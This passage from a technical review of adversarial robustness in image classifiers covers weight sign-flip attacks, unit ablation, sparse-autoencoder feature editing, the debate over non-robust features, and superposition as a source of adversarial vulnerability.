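Early filters often detect edges. For example, a filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) looks at three neighbouring pixels in a row. On a flat patch with brightness (5, 5, 5) it gives −5 + 0 + 5 = 0, and on an edge with brightness (0, 5, 10) it gives 10. Flipping the first sign changes the weights to (1, 0, 1), and both the flat patch and the edge now give 10. The filter now measures brightness, so it no longer distinguishes an edge from a flat area.

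Flipping the other sign as well gives (1, 0, −1), which again detects edges, but ones that get darker from left to right. The second flip partly repairs the damage from the first, so the attack flips only one weight in each filter. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips reduced accuracy by 81%. Adding a third flip in a filter that already had one cut the reduction to 47%, whereas adding it in a different filter raised the reduction to 94%.

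The weights in later layers were learned when this filter's output indicated an edge, and they haven't changed. Suppose a unit in the next layer detects vertical lines by adding the filter's outputs at three positions, one above another, subtracting 20 and replacing a negative total with zero. With the intact filter, a flat area gives 0 and an edge gives 30 − 20 = 10. With the damaged filter, both give 10. A brighter flat area, (10, 10, 10), gives 20 at each position and 60 − 20 = 40, so a blank white wall now activates the line detector four times as strongly as a real edge does. Any later unit that detects window frames or fence posts receives these false lines too. The network applies the same filter everywhere in every picture, so changing one weight can corrupt the whole representation.

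Galil and colleagues saw the error spread this way in systems that locate objects. They flipped one sign in the ResNet-101 that supplies features to Mask R-CNN, which outlines and names each object. Mask R-CNN still outlined a dog accurately but misclassified it. After one flip, YOLOv8-seg missed the dog and wrongly detected a bird on its tail.

Since so few weights matter, protecting them should help. Galil and colleagues used their ranking to choose weights whose signs the attacker could not change. They then ran an older attack that searches for damaging flips by repeatedly computing gradients on real pictures. The table shows how much of its accuracy each network lost when the attacker could make up to ten flips.

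| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

In ResNet-50, 0.001% of the weights is only 250. MobileNet-V2 still lost almost half its accuracy with 1% protected, although the paper concludes that this much protection stops the attack on every model. Which weights are protected matters more than how many. In a separate test with 100,000 random flips, protecting a small share of the largest weights preserved much of the accuracy, while protecting a random 20% of the signs barely helped.

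### Why removing a unit often does little

These results seem to conflict with earlier experiments in which researchers switched off whole units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set units' activations to zero in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" meant one filter's output at every position. They wanted to know whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the important ones, and measured this selectivity as

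$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for ambulances and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance to the network. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was negative, at −0.428. Networks that relied more on individual units also seemed to have learned poorly. Those trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy much faster as the researchers removed units.

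However, average accuracy can hide large losses in individual classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place, with one unit that responded to beds. Removing that unit reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that gains in other classes can offset such losses in the average.

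Picking the most affected class after the fact exaggerates the effect somewhat, since some of the 365 classes will always do worse by chance. But the affected classes usually matched what the unit detected, such as waterfalls, fountains and hot springs for a waterfall unit. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units made almost no difference.

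A network can survive the loss of most units and still collapse after two sign flips. Removing the edge filter from the earlier example gives the line detector zero everywhere, so it misses real lines but doesn't respond to lines that aren't there. Other filters may detect some of the same edges. The flipped filter gives the line detector strong false signals from every flat area, and the intact filters can't cancel them. The position of the change also matters. Morcos and colleagues removed many units from the last three layers of their convolutional networks, where fewer later steps can magnify an error. They also removed the units in random order, and random sign flips are fairly harmless as well. None of these studies flipped and removed the same parts of the same network, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

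Large weights were important in both kinds of experiment. In AlexNet, the total size of a unit's weights was the only property associated with greater damage both overall and to single classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that a unit's incoming weights indicate how important it is.

### Sparse autoencoders

Since features often don't match single units, a sparse autoencoder offers a finer tool than removing a unit. It takes a layer's activation vector $h$, computes a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and rebuilds the vector from them:

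$$z = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimize

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalizes the total activation, which favours a few well-chosen features. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and all feature directions have length 1. A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can produce the vector alone with an activation of 5. Two features along the axes need activations of 3 and 4, for a total of 7, so the single feature has the smaller penalty. A variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input.

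The rebuilt vector should still contain what a classifier needs. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained simple linear classifiers on the original vectors and on the sparse features. On ImageNet, using the sparse features raised accuracy from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2 and from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP, but lowered it from 80.1% to 78.3% for a ResNet. The sparse features were less reliable on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, where they lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 75.2% to 66.3%.

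The evidence for a class is usually spread over many features. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports that a standard autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy was 3% with one feature switched on, 35% with 50, and 64% with all 49,152. Removing a single feature will therefore often leave the answer unchanged.

### Raising, lowering and removing one feature

To edit feature $k$, a researcher can multiply its activation by a factor $\gamma$. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, apply the resulting change to the original vector:

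$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the feature's direction. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. Replacing $h$ with the autoencoder's rebuilt vector would also introduce the autoencoder's errors, and the researcher couldn't tell their effect from that of the edit.

In the three-unit example of the whale with the baseball, stitching has an activation of 2, and the shark logit is 8.5 while the whale logit is 6.5. Setting stitching to zero subtracts 2 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) from the vector (4.6, 2.8, 3) and restores (3, 4, 3). The whale logit is then higher again, at 6.5 to 5.5, although the baseball is still in the picture. Doubling stitching instead raises the shark logit to 11.5. Multiplying stitching has no effect on the original photograph, where its activation is 0, so the researcher would have to add a fixed amount of the stitching direction.

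Experiments on a real network need controls, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good design for a ConvNeXt classifier. The design calls for removing a feature either at the position where it is most active or at all 49 positions, and comparing the effect with that of removing a random feature. It also calls for passing the activations through the autoencoder without removing anything, to measure the damage from imperfect reconstruction alone.

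Only some features give useful control over the output. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that 10–15% of CLIP's units and sparse features were steerable. Because the autoencoders have far more features than the network has units, they still added thousands of steerable features. Suppressing selected features, which worked best in the middle layers, improved results on faces, on birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, and on pictures with misleading words. Hufe and colleagues also reduced CLIP's weakness to misleading words, by disabling attention heads.

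In ordinary sparse autoencoders, people have to work out what each feature means after training. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead reserved part of the autoencoder for concepts they chose in advance, and trained it with labels showing whether and where each concept appeared. They then studied photographs of faces that a classifier had assigned to the wrong gender. They raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men labelled female, and lowered both to 0 for women labelled male. These edits corrected many of the errors. They worked better in the deeper layers of a vision transformer, but worked in both early and late layers of a ResNet-18.

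The experiment shows that these concepts influence the classifier's answer. It is weaker evidence that a faint beard signal caused the original mistakes, because the researchers knew the right answer and pushed each face towards it. A strong enough push could correct an error that had a different cause.

Ding and colleagues also measured how pixel attacks affect the concept scores. They summarized the scores' uncertainty as entropy, which is low when scores are near 0 or 1 and high when they are near 0.5. In one transformer layer, the average entropy for faces rose from 0.22 to 0.38 after Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack. For ImageNet photographs, the entropy in the transformer's first layer fell from 0.23 to 0.17, so an attack can also make the scores look less uncertain. Using entropy from a single layer to detect attacked pictures gave an AUC of 0.87 to 0.97, depending on the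 model and dataset. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random attacked picture a higher score than a random untouched one. As with image filters, an attacker who knew about the detector could design an attack to evade it.

### What makes a feature active

Sparse features, like units, can be hard to identify from the pictures that activate them most. Gu and colleagues describe a feature whose top pictures showed birds with pale tails, but it could equally have represented the tail's pose or flight. They edited the feature in an image encoder and used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter, which showed that the feature represented the tail's color.

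To test such explanations, they showed GPT-5.6 Terra two new photographs and asked which one activated a given feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. When given only the pictures that most activated bird features from the encoder DINOv3, the model was right 66.3% of the time. Adding the edited pictures raised this to 68.2%, adding pictures with low activation instead raised it to 73.0%, and adding both raised it to 74.8%. The low-activation pictures helped more than the edited ones, but the edits still improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of encoder and dataset.

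The position of the activation can also mislead, as with the roaring-face feature that Han and colleagues described. In one picture, another of their CLIP features, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but a pile of spilled pills together with a frowning face elsewhere had activated it. When they inspected the first 100 features in each layer, they judged such mismatches to be rare before layer 9 and about 14% at layer 22. These judgements are partly subjective and the mismatches are a minority, but the later layers are also where features correspond most closely to whole objects and scenes.

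Editing avoids some of this guesswork, but it is imprecise. When Gu and colleagues tried to raise or lower a feature of individual patches, its activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. To change a feature of the vector that summarizes the whole picture, they combined several patch features that influenced it, and this worked 87.0% of the time.

Pushing the patches directly along the gradient of the summary feature, much as PGD does with pixels, worked only for very small pushes. Beyond about 1% of the length of the patch vectors, the decoded picture became incoherent, and the target feature responded less when the picture was fed back into the encoder. The combination of patch features allowed much larger pushes and changed the picture gradually, for example turning a bird's brown neck grey with black spots.

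## Features that predict well but break easily

Editing a feature shows how a network uses it, but not why the network learned a feature that a tiny pixel change can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that training photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, and that a network trained only for accuracy learns these patterns along with features such as ears and wheels. On this view, an attack works by reversing patterns that are good evidence of the class in ordinary pictures.

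### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a choice between two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that over the whole dataset its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, which means that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

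It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change in the permitted set $\Delta$, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A non-robust feature is one that passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose dogs have label 1 and cats −1, and two features, one for ears and one for fur, each start from a dot product between the pixel values and a pattern of length 1. The ear measurement averages 3 for dogs and −3 for cats, with a standard deviation of 5 over all pictures. The fur measurement averages 0.32 for dogs and −0.32 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The usefulness of each feature is then 3/5 = 0.6 for ears and 0.32/0.4 = 0.8 for fur, so fur is the better predictor.

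An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can move either measurement by up to 0.5. After scaling, that is 0.1 for ears but 1.25 for fur. The robust usefulness of ears is therefore 0.5, while that of fur is −0.45, which means that the fur feature now points to the wrong animal on average. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the general rule for a linear feature with pattern $a$. With a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, its robust usefulness is

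$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_2}{\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma}$$

where $\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$. Patterns along which photographs differ little are therefore the easiest to reverse.

If the ear and fur measurements follow bell curves within each class and vary independently, a classifier that uses only ears labels 77% of pictures correctly, and the best classifier that uses both labels 94% correctly. Training for accuracy alone will therefore produce the classifier that uses both, even though its accuracy falls to 39% under attack, while the ear classifier's falls only to 73%.

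The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad. Goh shows that combining a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the attacker only disturbs the useless part. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends mainly on two experiments.

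### Training without the fragile patterns

If fragile patterns in the data make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on pictures without those patterns should produce a sturdier network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially, that is, on pictures perturbed to be as misleading as possible within a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture of this size, that budget shifts each colour value by about 2.3/255.
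2. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network represented the two almost identically in its last layer before the logits. They set no limit on the total change.
3. They gave the adjusted picture the label of the picture whose representation it now matched.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs.

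Because the starting picture was unrelated, patterns that the robust network ignored should have had no consistent link to the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
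| Ordinary pictures, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Pictures matched to the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Pictures matched to the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy against attacks with the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. Accuracy also rose when the new network had a different architecture, so the pictures don't merely encode the first network's weights. But the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and all its robustness ultimately came from that network.

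Later measurements made the gain look smaller. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* using AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. Their network kept 19.5% accuracy, close to the original 21.9%, when changes to the pictures were limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5, but only 12.4% when they were limited to a maximum norm of 4/255. When the network was trained without the routine step of randomly flipping and cropping the pictures, these figures fell to 8.2% and 4.3%.

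### Learning from wrong labels

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile patterns are enough on their own to classify ordinary photographs.

1. Train a ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures in the ordinary way.
2. Assign each training picture a new class. In one version, the new class is random (and occasionally the right one). In the other, it is always the next class in the list, so birds become cats and cats become deer.
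3. Use PGD to change the picture slightly, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Label the altered picture with the new class.
5. Train a second network on the altered pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the second network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly after training with random classes and 43.7% after training with next classes. The researchers also used nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, with a budget of 3. On these groups, the network scored 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with next classes, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. These figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the groups are dogs. If each class supplies equally many test pictures, always answering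 "dog" would be right about 58% of the time.

The next-class result is more surprising because every picture in that training set that visibly shows a cat is labeled "deer", and the pictures labeled "cat" show birds. A network that learned from visible features such as ears and whiskers would call an ordinary cat a deer and get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. Only the perturbations that PGD added to the birds connect the label "cat" with real cats. Since the second network recognized 43.7% of ordinary photographs, the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the class. If PGD had exploited only quirks of the first network, what the second network learned would not have helped it classify new pictures.

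Nakkiran points out that the result also implies a way to sabotage training. An attacker who changed every CIFAR-10 training picture within the same limit, while leaving all the labels correct, could make the trained network assign 43.7% of ordinary photographs to a neighbouring class.

### Could something else have taught the network?

A perturbation too small to change what a picture shows can still slightly change a robust feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is at first unrelated to them. The attack then moves each picture's feature value 0.1 towards the value for its assigned label, and a network trained on enough pictures can learn from that small, consistent difference.

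Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten linear features that were provably robust within a budget of 0.25. A linear classifier trained on only these features of the random-class pictures reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. This is a lower limit, since more complex robust features might leak more. So a good part of the 63.3% may not come from fragile patterns.

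The next-class pictures don't have this problem. In the two-class example, a cat labelled "dog" still has a feature value of 0.9 after the attack, so the sturdy feature still supports the wrong association. Goh's classifier scored 6.8% after training on those pictures, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that fragile patterns plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbing any images. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, until it classified 63.1% of the test photographs correctly, and used it to label all 50,000 training photographs. He kept only the 18,768 that it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test photographs. In another experiment, he used a network that recognized handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network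 trained on those labelled pictures recognized 91% of real digits. Wallace explains both results as distillation, in which the second network learns what the first has learned by training on its labels, even when every label is wrong.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had originally proposed distillation of features. If a network labels a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs, a second network can learn the same association, which will help it recognize real frogs. That answer is fair, but it makes the result somewhat less surprising. Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels is common, and in his pictures the clue can be as visible as a green background. The evidence for fragile clues comes from the next-class experiment, where the budget limited changes to at most 0.5, too little to make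 a bird look like a cat.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

The hypothesis also offers an explanation of transfer. Two networks trained on photographs of the same things should learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class pictures made with a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the ones that had learned most from the next-class pictures. This result fits the hypothesis, though five architectures are a small sample.

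Nakkiran looked for adversarial examples without this shared content. He attacked a ResNet-18, $f$, while ten other ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, had to go on giving the correct answer. For a picture with true class $y$ and target class $t$, the search minimizes

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

A pattern that all the networks associate with the target raises the second term, so the search avoids it and finds weaknesses specific to $f$. Nakkiran tested the pictures on a newly trained network, then repeated the next-class experiment with them. The last two columns show how the network from that experiment classified ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

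| Budget and attack | Misled the original network | Misled a new network | Correct class after training | Next class after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Maximum norm 8/255, Nakkiran | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Euclidean norm 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Euclidean norm 2.5, Nakkiran | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

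Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the network they were designed for almost every time, but rarely fooled other networks. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned to call cats deer and learned nothing about the real classes. An adversarial example may therefore contain a useful pattern or not, depending on how the attacker searches for the example.

He also constructed a dataset that has no fragile patterns by any reasonable standard. Each picture is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to alter its answer for almost every test picture. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training early, so the weakness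 here came entirely from overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause inside the network.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they never meant that useful features cause all adversarial examples, only that they cause too many for better training against overfitting to remove the problem. They also see Nakkiran's non-transferring pictures as support for their explanation of transfer, since networks also failed to learn from those pictures. This is a good reply on transfer, but there is less support for their argument that networks trained on next-class pictures learn the fragile patterns more readily than the visible ones. In Nakkiran's test with ordinary PGD, this held with the Euclidean budget, but with the maximum-norm budget the network followed the visible content more often.

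In 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues used public image encoders to mislead closed commercial multimodal models. Their results also fit the idea that separately trained models share fragile features. However, they tested only whether the attack transferred, not whether the altered patterns help to recognize ordinary photographs, so the results can't distinguish useful features from other weaknesses the models share.

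### Other training methods

All the networks in the 2019 experiments learned from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues tested whether the fragile patterns are also useful to networks that learn without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one picture and different vectors to different pictures. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and in diffusion training, it learns to remove noise.

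The researchers started from unrelated pictures and changed each by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 to match the representations of a network trained in the ordinary way on labelled data. They then used each method to train a network on these pictures, added a linear classifier, and tested it on ordinary photographs. They report each accuracy as a share of what the same method reaches when trained on natural pictures.

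On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the share for the fragile pictures was 65% with labelled training, but only 14% with diffusion and 7% with contrastive learning. For pictures built from robust features, it was 88%, 86% and 78%. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning reached 43% with the fragile pictures and 79% with the robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning, not real properties of the things in the photographs.

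That conclusion uses "useful" differently from Ilyas and colleagues, who call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, whether or not a particular method learns it. Training without labels does little to favour a very faint pattern when the visible picture shows something else, and contrastive learning also crops and recolours its pictures, which may destroy the pattern. Poor results could therefore mean that these methods don't learn fragile patterns even when the patterns predict the class.

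A reversed version of the experiment partly answers this objection. Li and colleagues extracted fragile patterns from a contrastive network and used them to train other networks on CIFAR-10. Contrastive learning reached 41.8% accuracy on ordinary photographs, but labelled training reached only 22.2%, even though it favours any pattern that predicts the label. So the patterns a network picks up do seem to depend on how it learned.

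Adversarial examples transferred easily between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. The attacker's choice of objective explains part of this gap. In one CIFAR-10 test, attacking the contrastive training objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Pushing the picture's representation away from its original value lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and attacking the label directly lowered it to 0.8%.

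Labelled photographs can teach a network fragile patterns that help it predict the labels, but the data alone don't determine which patterns it learns. Engstrom and colleagues wrote in 2019 that some architectures might be unable to learn the features that cause adversarial examples in others.

### Recognizable shapes in the noise

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, and a single perturbation looks like static. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that noise hides recognizable shapes in the perturbation. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes with 270 different networks. For each photograph, they used ten slightly noisy copies per network and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. If the noise is independent from network to network, averaging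 reduces it by a factor of about 16 and preserves whatever the perturbations share.

The averaged perturbations showed outlines of sharks, frogs and other objects in the original photographs. People who saw only these perturbations, rescaled to make them visible, chose the right class from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, against 5% by guessing. The network VGG-16 correctly classified 56% of the averaged perturbations, but only 5.5% of the perturbations from a single ResNet-50. In these untargeted attacks, the shape was a faint negative of the object, so adding it to the photograph reduced the object's contrast. Targeted attacks more often added features of the target class.

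The recognizable part also caused most of the drop in accuracy. With each pixel value shifted by 0.02, perturbations from the single network lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while the averaged ones lowered it to 13.2%. Keeping only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. Keeping only the background part lowered it to between 61% and 69%. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that random shifts of the same size did not affect the networks' decisions.

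Averaging keeps what the networks share and removes what is specific to each, so this is good evidence that people can recognize much of the part that transfers. It is weaker evidence about the perturbation from any one network, because averaging discards most of that perturbation. It is also consistent with the definition of a non-robust feature, which depends on how easily a small change can reverse the feature, not on whether a person can see it. In the dog and cat example, the fragile feature could be either a faint outline or an invisible texture. The clearest results come from untargeted attacks, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' wrong-label experiment used targeted ones.

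### A limit that applies to every classifier

Some researchers explain adversarial examples without reference to learned features at all. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit on every possible way of dividing pictures into classes. They consider all pictures of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels and a finite number of brightness levels, and call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one picture and at most half of all possible pictures. Only one class can be larger than that. For any $c > 0$, fewer than a fraction $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the pictures in an interesting class keep their label under every change of size up to

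$$\left(2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n\right)^{1/\max(p,1)}$$

where $p$ specifies the norm. For $p = 0$, the size is the number of colour values changed.

For a 224 by 224 colour picture and $c = 1.5$, the fraction is 2.2% and the size is 584. So changing at most 584 of the 150,528 colour values (0.4%) is enough to move about 98% of the pictures in any interesting class to another class. A second theorem covers changes measured by the Euclidean norm. With 8-bit colour, a change of length 6.0 is enough for the same 98%. Shifting every value by 4/255 gives a change of about that length.

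The proof treats each possible picture as a point and connects two pictures if they differ in a single colour value. If a set contains at most half of the points, adding every point within about $n$ steps makes it much larger. A class therefore cannot have many pictures farther than that from its border, because it would then have to be larger than it is.

The theorem assumes nothing about how a classifier works, but it counts every possible picture equally, and almost all possible pictures look like static. A classifier could be sensitive to small changes in nearly all of these and still be robust on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network kept 70.9% accuracy under changes of Euclidean size up to 0.5, which reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, although the theorem applies to both. For pictures of that size, the theorem's limit is about 3.4, nearly seven times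 as large as the changes tested.

A change of class can also be correct. An attacker who may alter 584 colour values can replace a patch of nearly 14 by 14 pixels, enough to draw a small object that changes what the picture shows. Dai and Gifford accept that the limit also applies to people, as long as people leave at least half of all possible pictures, such as random static, without a label. The theorem therefore can't explain why networks make mistakes that people don't.

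Dai and Gifford show that the limit could not be much smaller and still hold for every classifier. Their example is a rule that adds up all the colour values in an image and answers according to whether the total is above or below the midpoint. This rule uses only brightness, but the same theorem applies to it and to a network that detects fur, wheels and stitching. Finding out which features a classifier uses, and whether they are fragile on real photographs, therefore requires experiments on that classifier.

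## Features that share directions inside a network

Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to patterns in photographs that predict the class but are easy to reverse. Another explanation is superposition, in which feature directions overlap. Activating one feature then also changes the readings of others, and an attacker may be able to exploit this.

### Storing more features than dimensions

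Overlapping directions are common in ordinary classifiers. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers, so the directions for the classes can't all be at right angles to one another.

Features can share directions because most features are absent from most pictures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. A network can store the difference between their activations, $h = a_1 - a_2$. When only one feature is present, its activation is $\max(0, h)$ if it is the first and $\max(0, -h)$ if it is the second. If both have an activation of 3, $h$ is zero and both readings are wrongly zero, but such errors are less common when the features are rarer. With very rare features, these two readings recover almost all the variation in both, whereas any purely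 linear reading misses at least half of it.

In a larger layer, the reading of feature $j$ is the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. If every direction has length 1, substituting $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference, to which every other active feature adds its activation multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the direction being read. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the cosines are zero and the reading is exact.

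Suppose a target feature overlaps 200 others, each with a cosine of 0.1. A typical photograph might activate five of them at strength 1, which adds 0.5 to the target's reading. The next layer can filter this out by subtracting 1 and then replacing negative totals with zero. But an attacker who raises all 200 by 0.06 each adds 1.2, which is more than the layer subtracts.

### How much an attacker gains

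Suppose the attacker can change the features' activations by a total Euclidean length of 1. If the target is at right angles to everything else, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on the target, which moves its reading by 1. With the 200 overlapping features, the reading changes by

$$\delta_0 + 0.1 \sum_{i=1}^{200} \delta_i$$

where $\delta_0$ is the change to the target's own activation and $\delta_i$ is the change to another feature's. The best attack is proportional to the coefficients $(1, 0.1, \ldots, 0.1)$ and moves the reading by their length:

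$$\sqrt{1 + 200 \times 0.1^2} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

The same budget therefore moves the reading 1.73 times as far as it would if the directions were at right angles. The attack raises the target feature's activation by 0.58 and that of each other feature by 0.058. Two-thirds of the movement comes from interference, and an attacker who did not change the target feature at all could still move its reading by 1.41.

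No arrangement of the features can eliminate this effect. For $M$ features in $m$ dimensions, the quantity under the square root averages at least $M/m$ across the features. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the average is at least 5, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2.

These factors are fairly modest for a single layer, but they can multiply across layers. If five layers each gave the full 1.73, the combined factor would be about 16, though a real network might not pass on the whole gain. Overlap helps only when many separate changes to the input add up in a smaller space. If the budget instead limited how far the attacker could move the vector $h$ directly, overlap would give no advantage, because the best move would be straight along $v_j$ whether or not other features shared that direction.

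### Toy models with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea with networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\, W^\top h + b)$$

If we ignore the constants $b$ and the final step, row $j$ of $W^\top W$ shows how much each input affects the rebuilt value of feature $j$. Without superposition, the first row is $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. With superposition, it is more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \ldots)$, so an attacker can also change the first feature's rebuilt value through the other inputs. When attacks were limited to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. However,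 Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

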